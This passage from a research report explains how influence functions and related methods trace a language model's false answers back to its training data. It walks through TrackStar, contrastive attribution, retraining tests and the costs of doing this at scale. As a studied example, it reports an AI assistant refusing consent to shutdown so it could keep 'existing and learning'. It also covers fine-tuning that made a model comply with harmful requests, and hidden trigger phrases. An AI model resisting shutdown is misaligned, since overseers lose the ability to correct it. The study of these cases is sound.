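| One 1950 document | 1956.67 | +1.67 | +1.25 |
| All three 1950 documents | 1970 | +15 | +3.75 (three estimates added) |

A search for "1955" would find nothing, but the influence scores show which documents raised the answer and which lowered it. They don't show which documents caused the error, because that depends on when the person was actually born. The 1970 document caused it if the person was born in 1950, and the other three did if the person was born in 1970.

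The four influences, one of 15 and three of −5, add up to zero. Influences always sum to zero at an exact minimum, because training stops where the documents' pushes balance. A score therefore measures how strongly one document pushes, not its share of the responsibility for the answer.

Testing duplicates one at a time understates their joint effect, as with the two imagined web pages that credited Karpathy with AlexNet. Adding up the estimates for the three 1950 documents gives only a quarter of the true change.

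Even for single documents, the estimates are three-quarters of the true changes, because the formula leaves out how removing a document changes the Hessian. In this example the true change is $n/(n-1)$ times the estimate, so with a million documents the two would be almost identical.

A real language model would give each year a probability, perhaps 75% for 1950 and 25% for 1970, instead of averaging them. But it can still combine documents into a claim that appears in none of them.

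### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries. Each training document also has its own gradient, with one number for every parameter. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) notes that calculating the gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining the model.

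Neural network training also doesn't reach the unique minimum that influence functions assume. Many different parameter settings can fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training early, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse. Grosse and colleagues replaced the Hessian with a related matrix, $G+\lambda I$, that is always invertible. This slightly changes what the score measures. It now estimates what would happen if someone nudged the finished model towards or away from an example while penalising changes to its parameters and its other outputs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) interprets influence functions for neural networks in the same way.

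When $f$ is the log-probability of an answer, the score is the product of the answer's loss gradient, the inverse Hessian and the training example's loss gradient. Researchers can multiply the first two once for each question, then multiply the result by each training example's gradient. The methods differ mainly in how they simplify the Hessian.

Gradient similarity scores a document by how closely its gradient points in the same direction as the answer's gradient, without using the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss. The method comes from TracIn, which adds up such comparisons over checkpoints saved during training. Sindlinger and colleagues tested a version that uses only the final checkpoint, so it also ignores the history of training.

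TrackStar, from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, keeps a rough version of the curvature. It turns each gradient into a much shorter vector:

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}\qquad\text{score}=\frac{G(z)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert}\cdot\frac{G(q)}{\lVert G(q)\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the question together with the answer. Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$, the typical size of each parameter's gradient, stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating. The random projection $P$ compresses each gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536 while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients. The matrix $R$ estimates the curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together. Chang and colleagues also include gradients from the test questions in $R$, which reduces the weight of anything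 the questions have in common, such as the phrase "is located in the following country".

The last step rescales every vector to length 1. Without it, long and irrelevant passages often rank highest because their gradients are large. But rescaling discards information about the size of the effect, so we can use TrackStar scores to rank documents but not to predict how far the answer's probability would fall. Rescaling can also favour very short texts. Sindlinger and colleagues, who also rescaled their gradients, found fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." among the most influential sentences. LESS, one of the gradient methods that Jiao and colleagues tested, is similar to TrackStar without $R$.

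Chang and colleagues could search all 365 million passages (about 160 billion tokens) used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The stored vectors took up 87 terabytes, but the researchers had to calculate them only once. For each new question, they had to calculate just one more gradient.

K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) simplifies the curvature differently. At each token, the gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the layer's input and an error signal at its output. K-FAC assumes that they vary independently, so it can describe the layer's curvature with one matrix for the inputs and one for the error signals. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 2 million in total. K-FAC discards any interaction between layers and any dependence between a layer's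 inputs and its error signals. EK-FAC, the version that Grosse and colleagues used, recovers some of this information by measuring the curvature again along the main directions that K-FAC finds.

*Bergson* (2026) describes an open-source library that runs many of these methods on models with billions of parameters, spreading the work over several machines. The library also includes unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's effect through the steps of training instead of assuming that training reached a minimum. Sindlinger and colleagues say such methods could match the leave-one-out effect more closely but are hard to scale to many questions.

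### Influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters, calculating influence only through the MLP layers. Before their study, the largest models anyone had used influence functions on were image models with 300 million parameters.

The researchers limited the search in two ways. In the first, they kept only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the question, which could miss documents related in meaning but not in wording. In the second, they took at least 10 million sequences without filtering and used each training gradient for dozens of questions at once. Even the second method covered only a fraction of the pretraining text, so they probably missed some sequences with more influence than the ones they found.

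Influence was concentrated, but not in a handful of training sequences. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the question. An influence score of 1 means that adding another copy of a sequence would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for the eight questions whose distributions the paper plots.

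If a typical false claim is like these answers, no single document is likely to explain it. Deleting a sequence with a score of 0.1 would reduce the answer's probability by only about 10%. Reducing the probability to a tenth of its original value would require deleting about 23 such sequences, assuming their effects add up.

The most influential training text also changed with the size of the model. In one example, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying that it would like "to continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the top sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the response but were about unrelated subjects, including the history of the Anglican Church. For the largest, the top sequence was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal talks with a crew that is about to leave it behind, a kind of influence that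 a keyword search would be poor at finding.

Word order mattered more than the researchers expected. A training sequence had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. When the researchers reversed the order, the influence fell almost to zero. A page that mentions Karpathy before AlexNet might therefore contribute far more to the false answer than a page that mentions AlexNet first, even though BM25 would score them alike.

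Some high-scoring sequences looked irrelevant, and their influence often came from a few tokens. Grosse and colleagues usually left these sequences out of their examples, but they could not tell whether the scores were mistakes or real effects.

Many of the answers studied came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the influence scores were calculated for smaller models that had only been pretrained. The scores can therefore help explain why pretraining made an answer possible, but not why the assistant gave it.

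### Comparing the false answer with the true one

An article about famous deep-learning papers could raise the probability of the AlexNet title and also of the papers that Karpathy did write. It might have a high influence score for the false answer even though removing it would do little to correct the error. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, therefore subtracted a document's influence on the true answer from its influence on the false one:

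$$\Delta I(z)=I_{\text{false}}(z)-I_{\text{true}}(z)$$

Suppose document A raises the log-probability of the false answer by 0.30 and that of the true answer by 0.29, while document B raises the log-probability of the false answer by 0.10 and lowers that of the true answer by 0.05. Document A has more influence on the false answer, but its contrastive score, the difference between the two changes, is only 0.01. Document B scores 0.15, so it is the better candidate for removal.

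The subtraction makes little difference for a classifier with two possible labels, because anything that makes one label more likely makes the other less likely. A language model has many possible outputs, so making one false answer less likely may only lead to another. The method therefore needs a corrected version of the output, which a person writes by changing as little of the original as possible.

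Ladhak and colleagues also avoided calculating a gradient for each training example. They made two copies of the trained model and trained each for a few steps, one on the corrected outputs and the other on the false ones. They then scored each training example by its loss under the corrected copy minus its loss under the false copy. A high score means correcting the errors made the example harder for the model to predict. They trained a classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest-scoring ones, and used it to find other bad examples.

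To test the method on errors with known causes, the researchers altered a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. If an article and its summary both mentioned England, they changed "England" to "China" in the summary half the time. They made three similar swaps, such as London to Belfast, and each swap affected between 0.4% and 1.2% of the training set. A small summarising model trained on this data began to make the same mistakes. They then gave each method five of these mistakes and had it rank the training examples.

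They measured success by average precision, which is 100 if every altered example ranks above every unaltered one. The contrastive method averaged 93.2 over the four swaps, compared with 12.9 for BM25 and 3.2 for TracIn. For the London and Belfast swap, they also tested parts of the method separately:

| Method | Average precision |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 96.4 |
| Without the classifier | 86.5 |
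| Without the classifier or the contrast | 17.7 |
| TracIn | 2.1 |
| TracIn with the contrast and the classifier | 86.8 |

Most of the gain comes from the contrast, probably because the corrected output gives the method information that BM25 and plain TracIn lack. In these tests, the false output and its correction differ only in the swapped name, so comparing them isolates the planted error. A real error may have several possible corrections, and each could lead the method to different documents.

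The researchers then studied real errors in a model that summarised *New York Times* articles. In 18.1% of its summaries, the model named a person who was not in the article. The researchers corrected 20 of these summaries by hand, used each method to choose training examples to remove, and retrained the model without them.

| Examples removed | Summaries naming someone not in the article |
| --- | --- |
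| None | 18.1% |
| 50,000 chosen by TracIn | 17.9% |
| 50,000 chosen by BM25 | 14.8% |
| 20,000 chosen by the contrastive method | 11.9% |
| About 23,000 with the same fault, found automatically | 7.1% |
| 50,000 chosen by the contrastive method | 5.2% |

This is strong evidence that the removed examples, as a group, caused many of the errors. Removing the same number of examples selected with TracIn had almost no effect, so the improvement did not come simply from having less training data. However, the summaries became slightly less similar to human-written ones.

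In another test, the model turned structured data about restaurants into descriptions, and sometimes added or left out details. With only five corrected examples, the contrastive method reduced its error rate from 6.1% to 2.8%. Handwritten rules for finding faulty training examples reduced it to 1.4%, but someone had to analyse hundreds of examples to write them.

In all these cases the training data contained the same kind of error as the output. Ladhak and colleagues acknowledge that removing examples might not help if a model has learned a misleading pattern from clean data. The experiments explain classes of errors, not individual ones. Removing 50,000 examples prevents most invented names, but it doesn't show which of those examples led to a particular name.

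### Later versions of the contrast

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried the contrast on larger models in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*. They fine-tuned three chat models with about 7 billion parameters on summaries with the same four swaps. An example could get a high score because of associations a model had already learned in pretraining, so the researchers calculated the same scores for each model before fine-tuning and subtracted them. They also averaged the scores over checkpoints from throughout fine-tuning.

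The table gives each method's AUROC for finding the altered examples, averaged over the four swaps.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 7B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ladhak and colleagues' method | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| BM25 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

For Llama 2 and the swap from England to China, the new method's AUROC was 0.93. It fell to 0.85 without the averaging and to 0.68 without the subtraction, so most of the improvement came from subtracting what the original model already knew. The subtraction requires a copy of the model from before it learned the false association. Researchers have one when the error comes from fine-tuning, but may not have a suitable one when it comes from pretraining.

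The older method's poor results are surprising because Ladhak and colleagues had reported AUROCs of about 0.98 or higher on the same swaps. Wu and colleagues used much larger models, a different amount of data and their own implementation, so it is hard to say which made the difference.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, argue that gradients over a model's parameters are too noisy, because each example's effect is spread thinly over billions of weights. They instead use the gradient with respect to the model's internal activity at one layer. For each example, they join the vector of activity at the end of the prompt to the vector of changes in activity that would make the first token of the response more likely. A training example scores highly if its combined vector is similar to that of the error.

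In one experiment, researchers planted false facts in the fine-tuning data by replacing "Ag", the chemical symbol for silver, with "Na", and "Canada" with "Korea". The models repeated these errors in 78% to 87% of tests, while models fine-tuned on clean data never made them. The method can also score the individual words of a training example, which could help a researcher find the swapped word in a long document. But the score measures similarity and isn't derived from the leave-one-out effect, so a high score is weaker evidence that removing the example would change the answer.

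### When no document contains the error

Chang and colleagues used TrackStar on ordinary errors rather than planted falsehoods. Their 8-billion-parameter model gave answers that didn't match the answer key for 1,592 of the 5,415 test questions, and the researchers retrieved the ten most influential passages for each of these answers. For 28.5% of them, at least one passage supported what the model had said. Many of these supported answers were correct. For example, the model said that Ricky Gervais works as an actor, but the answer key listed only "comedian".

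Most of the influential passages matched only part of the question or answer. When the model said the word "Présent" is English instead of French, one of the top passages was a web page that repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" over and over. The page does not mention "Présent", but it may have made "English" a more likely answer to any question about languages. Chang and colleagues conclude that the model often guesses from partial information.

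Partial matches are not enough to show that the model was guessing, because they are also common when the answer is right. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia and looked at facts the models had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact, 66% mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both.

Chang and colleagues ranked passages only by their influence on the wrong answer. Ranking them by the contrast might separate the two cases better. A page that repeats "English" should score highly on the contrast between "English" and "French", while a page that lists many languages should not. But Sindlinger and colleagues found that for facts, ranking sentences by the contrast gave similar results to ranking them by their influence on the correct answer alone. The contrast may therefore help less with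 facts from pretraining than it did with planted errors.

For the Karpathy error, one could look for the training examples that made the model answer at all by contrasting its answer with an apology instead of with another title. Many of those examples are probably in the fine-tuning data.

The quantity $f$ can also be the activity of a concept inside the model, rather than the probability of a word. *Concept Influence* (Sindlinger et al., 2026) reports that ordinary influence scores tend to find examples related to general concepts in a question, while using a specific concept as $f$ finds the relevant examples more directly. For example, $f$ could be the activity of the "known answer" features when Claude 3.5 Haiku processes Karpathy's name. The scores would then rank documents by how much they strengthened the signal that seems to have stopped the model from declining to answer. Only Anthropic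 could do this, because the calculation requires both the model's parameters and its training data.

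## How far can influence scores be trusted?

An influence score is meant to predict how a model would change if someone retrained it without one training example. Researchers can test these predictions on a small network by retraining it. The predictions are often wrong, partly because the scores estimate something slightly different from the effect of retraining.

### What the scores estimate in a neural network

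Large networks break the formula's assumptions about the minimum and the Hessian, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice. To find out why, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*) deleted one random training example, retrained the network and compared the actual change in test loss with the predicted change. They repeated this for 20 examples. The table gives the correlations between the actual and predicted changes for five networks that recognise handwritten digits.

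| Network | Retrained from scratch | Trained further from the finished network | PBRF (explained below) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions per network, the individual correlations are imprecise, but the predictions clearly say little about what retraining does. They agree much better with a quantity that Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF:

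$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta^s$ is the finished model's parameters, even if its training stopped early. The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data, the middle term makes the model worse at predicting the example $z$, and the last term penalises changes in the model's parameters. Setting $\epsilon=1/n$ corresponds to deleting the example. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the influence score as exact for this question, but that is true only of a very small change in an example's weight, and the score is an approximation for a full deletion.

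An influence score estimates the effect of a small change to the finished model. It does not estimate what a model trained without a given page would output, which is what most people mean when they ask whether that page caused the answer.

Bae and colleagues found three main reasons why influence scores differ from the results of retraining. A network retrained from scratch can settle on a different solution that fits the data equally well. The term that keeps the Hessian invertible also holds the parameters near their old values. And if training stopped early, further training improves the network in ways unrelated to the deleted example. This last effect was the largest in a small language model. Bae and colleagues argue that it makes retraining a worse guide to the example's influence than the scores are, since the extra improvement is irrelevant. That seems fair for early stopping, but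 it doesn't justify ignoring the different solutions a network might reach from scratch.

The numerical errors were much smaller in these networks, though they may matter more in language models. Sindlinger and colleagues applied K-FAC, an approximation to the Hessian, in three ways to 16 pairs of test sentences. Two ranked training sentences almost identically. The third, which follows Grosse and colleagues' procedure for scoring many questions at once, had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the other two. It found nearly as many relevant sentences in its top ten, so a researcher could reach similar general conclusions from quite different lists.

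### The same data can produce different models

Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so training twice on the same text gives two different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that this explains many failures of leave-one-out tests. The effect of one example is tiny compared with the differences between training runs.

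Suppose the log-probability of a false answer has a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, and deleting one page lowers its average by 0.01. Measuring this drop with a standard error half its size would take 20,000 runs with the page and 20,000 without it. If deleting a group of pages lowers the average by 1, two runs with the group and two without it would give the same relative precision.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose predicting how an example changes the whole distribution of models that training could produce. In a small regression task, removing one example barely moved the average prediction but made the retrained models disagree much more. Similarly, if a certain page were removed from the training data of a model that confabulates, the retrained models might name many different papers instead of all naming AlexNet, and averaging a score over the runs could hide that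 change.

They also give a reason to expect influence functions to work even when the training loss has no single lowest point. Another method, unrolled differentiation, takes more computation because it follows an example's effect through each step of training. They proved that, under certain conditions, its results approach those of the influence formula if training settles into any local minimum. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods' results rose to about 0.9 late in training. The proof is less reassuring for language models, because developers usually stop training them well before they settle.

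Deleting many examples at once makes the effect easier to distinguish from noise. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses a common test of this kind on GPT-2. The test takes 100 random subsets, each with half the training data, and adds up the scores of the examples in each. It then checks whether ranking the subsets by total score gives the same order as ranking them by the losses of models trained on them.

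Adding up the scores assumes that examples do not interact, but the three documents that gave the same birth year had a joint effect four times the sum of their estimates. Bae and colleagues found that the error from this assumption rose sharply as they removed more data. A test on random halves of the data is unlikely to reveal the problem, because a random half usually keeps some copies of any repeated claim. Tests on single examples or random halves therefore do not show whether the scores would find a group of pages that matter only in combination.

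### An early negative result

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that they mostly do not. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a mixture of harmless answers and 20 harmful ones. The model then complied with about 90% of harmful requests, compared with less than 1% after training on harmless answers alone. The harmful examples as a group caused this increase, so a good method should rank them highly. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was harmful. LiSSA and DataInf are two ways of estimating influence, and the last column is for a method that compares the model's internal activity on the request with its activity on each example.

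| Share of harmful examples | LiSSA | DataInf | Similarity of internal activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

In the last row, choosing an example at random would have done better than LiSSA and about as well as DataInf. For a request about insider trading, the training example DataInf ranked highest was advice on recycling paper. Influence functions also did poorly at matching answers to training examples with the same emotion or hidden trigger phrase, although they did well at matching by type of arithmetic problem.

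Li and colleagues give three explanations. Estimates of the inverse Hessian are inaccurate for such large models, it is unclear whether fine-tuning has converged, and a large change in the parameters does not always produce a large change in behaviour. They consider the last the most fundamental.

Much of the result may have a simpler explanation, which is that every mixture contained 20 harmful examples and the mixtures differed mainly in how many harmless examples could outrank them. Chang and colleagues saw the same pattern with TRAK, an earlier gradient method. Its score for finding sentences that state a fact, where 1 is perfect, was 0.40 when it searched among 300 other sentences and 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million. Examples with unusually large gradients caused much of the problem. Later methods rescale gradients to equal length, but Li and colleagues did not, so their results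 are weaker evidence against those methods.

### Finding the text that states a fact

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on the correct answers to all 5,415 of their questions. For each fact, they checked whether any of the top ten passages stated it. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each of those passages and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

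| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (compares meanings) | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Gradients without rescaling | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Rescaled gradients | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages affected the model about two and a half times as much. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices.

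The second measure favours gradient methods, though, because one training step moves the parameters along the passage's gradient, and the resulting change is close to what these methods calculate. The test also starts from the finished model. If the model learned a fact early in training from a page that states it, another step on that page may have little effect because the model already predicts it well, so the page could score poorly even if it was the original cause. Jiao and colleagues' experiments, which removed examples and retrained the model, are better evidence that gradient methods can find causes that keyword search misses, but they concern fine-tuning.

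Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a similar search with EK-FAC. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for two models from Cohere. A document containing the answer was among the 500 most influential for 55% of factual questions with the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% with the 35-billion-parameter one. Some of these documents were in Spanish or Portuguese, so a search for English words could easily miss them.

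These percentages are hard to interpret as success rates. The 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining text, so the most relevant documents for some questions may not have been included. The larger model's questions were also more obscure, which probably explains part of the difference between the models. To study failures, the researchers deliberately chose 40 questions for each model, half of which it had answered wrongly, and a document containing the right answer has no obvious reason to rank highly as an influence on a wrong answer.

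For arithmetic and algebra, documents containing the answer almost never ranked among the 500 most influential. The influential documents showed how to solve problems of the same type, sometimes in computer code. Tracing a calculation error might therefore lead to general instructions that the model misapplied and that don't mention the numbers in the question.

Ruis and colleagues also checked the scores by retraining. Removing the most influential documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data lowered its accuracy more than removing random documents or those chosen by gradient similarity. They could not repeat this check for pretraining.

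### Training with and without the facts

We can judge whether influence scores find the right text only if we know which text taught the model a fact. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tried to find this out by training models of the same type as GPT-2 twice, with and without the relevant sentences. They used a list of 7,731 facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland.

The researchers kept only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten sentences. This left 601 facts for a model trained on part of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and 3,221 for a model trained on Wikipedia. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the correct answer above all the alternatives in three differently worded sentences.

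For each learned fact, the researchers removed every sentence that contained both names. They also removed sentences with only one of the names if that name appeared fewer than 30,000 times in the training text. They trained a second model on what was left, then studied the facts that only the first model had learned.

| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the first model on the selected facts | 18.8% | 20.5% |
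| Accuracy after filtering | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Facts that only the first model had learned | 52 | 261 |
| Highest share of target sentences in the top ten | 35% | 26% |

Filtering reduced accuracy by only 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points, but the models changed more than these drops suggest. The first Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the selected facts, and the second lost 261 of them, or 40%. Since the total fell by only about 100, the second must have gained about 160 others. On Common Corpus, the first model had learned about 113 facts, and the second lost 52 of them and gained about 30.

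The second model could keep many facts because the filter left other evidence in place. The filter kept sentences that mention only France, because removing every mention of France would have taken out too much text. These sentences could make "France" a good guess for any question about a country. The filter also missed some sentences that refer to people and places by names it did not recognise. A model may also infer a fact from related ones, as Nadkarni and colleagues' retraining experiments suggest.

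Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to weaker competition between answers. With fewer sentences about Warsaw, for example, the model became less likely to choose Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic, so it could choose Prague instead. Another possible reason is the randomness that Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and the two models in a pair saw the data in different orders. Even without filtering, each model would probably have known some facts that the other didn't. If so, some of the 52 and 261 facts were lost by chance, and there is no good reason to expect the influence scores for those facts to identify the sentences that the filter removed.

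The researchers then ranked 5 million other sentences together with the target sentences for each fact. At best, target sentences made up 35% of the top ten on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. These figures are low for someone trying to find the source by reading the top ten, but they are far above chance. If a fact had 50 target sentences, about one in 10,000 random sets of ten sentences would include one.

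BM25 did worse than the best influence methods in this test, which seems to contradict Chang and colleagues. But the main ranking compared the correct sentence with a false one that differed only in the answer, such as "France" instead of "Germany", so BM25 had little to search for except the name of one country. It did substantially better when it could search for the whole correct sentence.

### Are the other sentences mistakes?

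Most of the ten top-scoring sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names in the fact. These sentences may still have influenced the answer, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the scores mostly find the wrong text. A model can learn that "Paris" and "France" are likely answers from sentences that contain only one of them. There are far more of these than sentences that contain both, so their combined effect on the answer could be large.

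The scoring also counts some plausible causes as mistakes. The filter removed many sentences that contained only one of the two names, because they might help teach the fact. But the researchers counted a top-ten sentence as a target only if it contained both names, so a high-ranking sentence with only a rare name counted against the method even though the filter had removed it.

The best support for this defence comes from a study of grammar. In October 2026, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* reported tests with 270 retrained language models, each with 67 million parameters. The researchers studied 15 grammatical patterns, such as the choice between "themselves" and "itself" in a complicated sentence. For each pattern, they scored the influence of every sentence in the training text and set aside those that directly contained the pattern. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the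 remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the text, and retrained the model.

Removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 patterns and all five starting models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The selection was specific, since removing the sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points and on other patterns by only 0.3. Removing the selected sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25.

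The researchers gave each retrained model the same starting parameters and data order as the model it was compared with, which controlled for much of the randomness. They also measured accuracy on sentences they had not used to calculate the scores. This is strong evidence that influence functions can find groups of sentences that matter even though none contains the pattern.

A test like the one for facts would have counted only sentences that directly contained the pattern as correct. Those typically made up 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and never more than 34.1%. The scores would therefore have looked poor, even though the rest of those sentences measurably affected what the model learned.

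The result does not show that every high-ranking sentence is a cause. The 60,000 sentences might include many irrelevant ones, and the result did not depend on the scores predicting the size of the drop. The largest drops generally came from patterns that the models had barely learned, which are easier to disrupt.

One of Sindlinger and colleagues' own grammar tests is also less favourable to influence scores. On sentences such as "The boy hurt himself", filtering out the relevant examples reduced the largest model's accuracy from 75% to 50%, which is chance. Those examples were clearly necessary, but they made up at most about 30% of the ten examples with the highest influence scores, while BM25 found them every time. Other sentences, such as one saying that the boy hurt his knee, may have helped the model use the necessary examples, but a method that ranks these sentences higher is a poor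 guide to which examples to remove.

Some sentences that rank highly for facts look like mistakes. In the Wikipedia tests, 22% of the high-ranking sentences had no finite verb. Most of these were fragments containing one of the names, the kind of short text that rescaling gradients favours. Chang and colleagues also found a few passages with no apparent connection to the question. The top passage for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit was an advertisement for a podcast about comics and films.

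Retraining could show whether these sentences matter. A researcher could retrain the model without the highest-ranking sentences that mention only Paris, then compare it with a model retrained without the same number of randomly chosen sentences that mention only Paris. If both removals harmed the model's answers equally, the scores would show only that sentences about Paris help the model answer questions about Paris.

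Measuring influence on a concept inside the model, instead of on the whole answer, might also avoid some of these sentences. In *Concept Influence*, Matthew Kowal and colleagues tested this on fine-tuning data, including cases where narrow training made a model misbehave more broadly. The method performed about as well as ordinary influence functions, and simple probe-based approximations were more than ten times faster.

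Speed is therefore the clearer advantage so far. Sindlinger and colleagues did not test concept scores on facts, and a model may not have a feature for every fact someone wants to trace.

### From facts to false claims

All the factual tests start with a true statement and check whether a method can find text that supports it. For a false claim, such text may not exist. If a model guessed, the cause may well be many sentences that each mention one of the names in the claim. The factual tests count those sentences as mistakes, so a low score is a poor measure of how well the method would explain a guess.

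If the top ten passages don't state a claim, a researcher still cannot conclude that the model guessed it. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the keyword search BM25 found a supporting passage for many correct answers for which TrackStar found none. TrackStar found support even less often for the model's wrong answers. This suggests that wrong answers have less support in the training text, but those for which TrackStar found no support may still have some. For the Karpathy error, it would make sense to use a keyword search to look for a page that states the falsehood, and influence scores to choose groups of pages to remove.

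Retraining noise is probably a bigger problem for errors than for well-learned facts. If AlexNet was only slightly more likely than another title, a model trained again on the same data might name the other title. The error would then disappear after removing almost any page. To guard against this, researchers would need to train several models on the full data and check how often the error returns.

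Researchers could then train several more models without the highest-ranking group of pages and compare them with models trained without a random group of pages that mention the same names equally often. Ladhak and colleagues' work on news summaries is the closest existing example, but it concerned fine-tuning and a whole class of errors. None of the pretraining studies described here includes such a test for a single false claim.

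## Could root causes be found for errors by the thousand?

Confirming which pages led to the AlexNet answer would require training several models to explain one false claim. A company whose model makes thousands of mistakes a day can't do that for each one. How many it can diagnose depends mostly on how much each additional diagnosis costs once the tools exist.

| Method | Access needed | Computing per error | Human labour | Checking the answer |
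| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe reading | Internal activity | One run of the model | Almost none once the probe exists | Change the signal and rerun the model |
| Prompt perturbations | Ability to send prompts, and sometimes word probabilities | Tens to hundreds of runs | Confirming that altered prompts produce the same error | Try new prompts |
| Attribution graph | Weights, and usually a transcoder | Minutes on a GPU | One to two hours | Change features and rerun the model |
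| Influence query | Weights, training data and usually stored gradients | Seconds to about a minute | Reading the top passages | Retrain without them |

Finding out that each claim is false adds to this work. If a person spent five minutes checking each claim, 10,000 claims would take 833 hours. A model with web search is cheaper but makes labelling mistakes.

### A budget for 10,000 false claims

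Suppose the claims come from a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the same 365 million passages as the one that Chang and colleagues studied. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so 16 billion here. Assume also that a GPU performs $2\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, about a fifth of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. If each claim comes with 1,000 tokens of text, reading a probe on all of them takes

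$$\frac{10{,}000\times1{,}000\times1.6\times10^{10}}{2\times10^{14}}=800\text{ seconds}$$

Nobody has diagnosed 10,000 errors with these methods, so every total below is an extrapolation. The last column shows what each one rests on.

| Step | One-time cost | Cost for 10,000 claims | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe reading | Labelled examples | 13 GPU-minutes | Estimated from the number of operations |
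| 512 variants of each prompt | None | 23 GPU-hours | Reported number of variants, assumed length of 200 tokens |
| Computing attribution graphs | 1,000 GPU-hours | 6,700 GPU-hours | Extrapolated from a smaller language model and an image model |
| People grouping and labelling the features | None | 10,000 to 20,000 hours | Reported time per graph, multiplied |
| A language model doing the same | None | $500 to $6,000 | Reported price per graph for a 2-billion-parameter model, multiplied |
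| Influence queries | 11,300 GPU-hours and 14 to 115 terabytes | 16 to 220 GPU-hours | Extrapolated from 2.2 million fine-tuning examples |
| People reading ten passages per claim | None | 1,700 hours | Assumed one minute per passage |

The figure of 512 variants comes from Sun and colleagues' search for trigger words. Tong and colleagues used at most 64 versions of a prompt, and using 64 here would reduce the 23 GPU-hours to about three.

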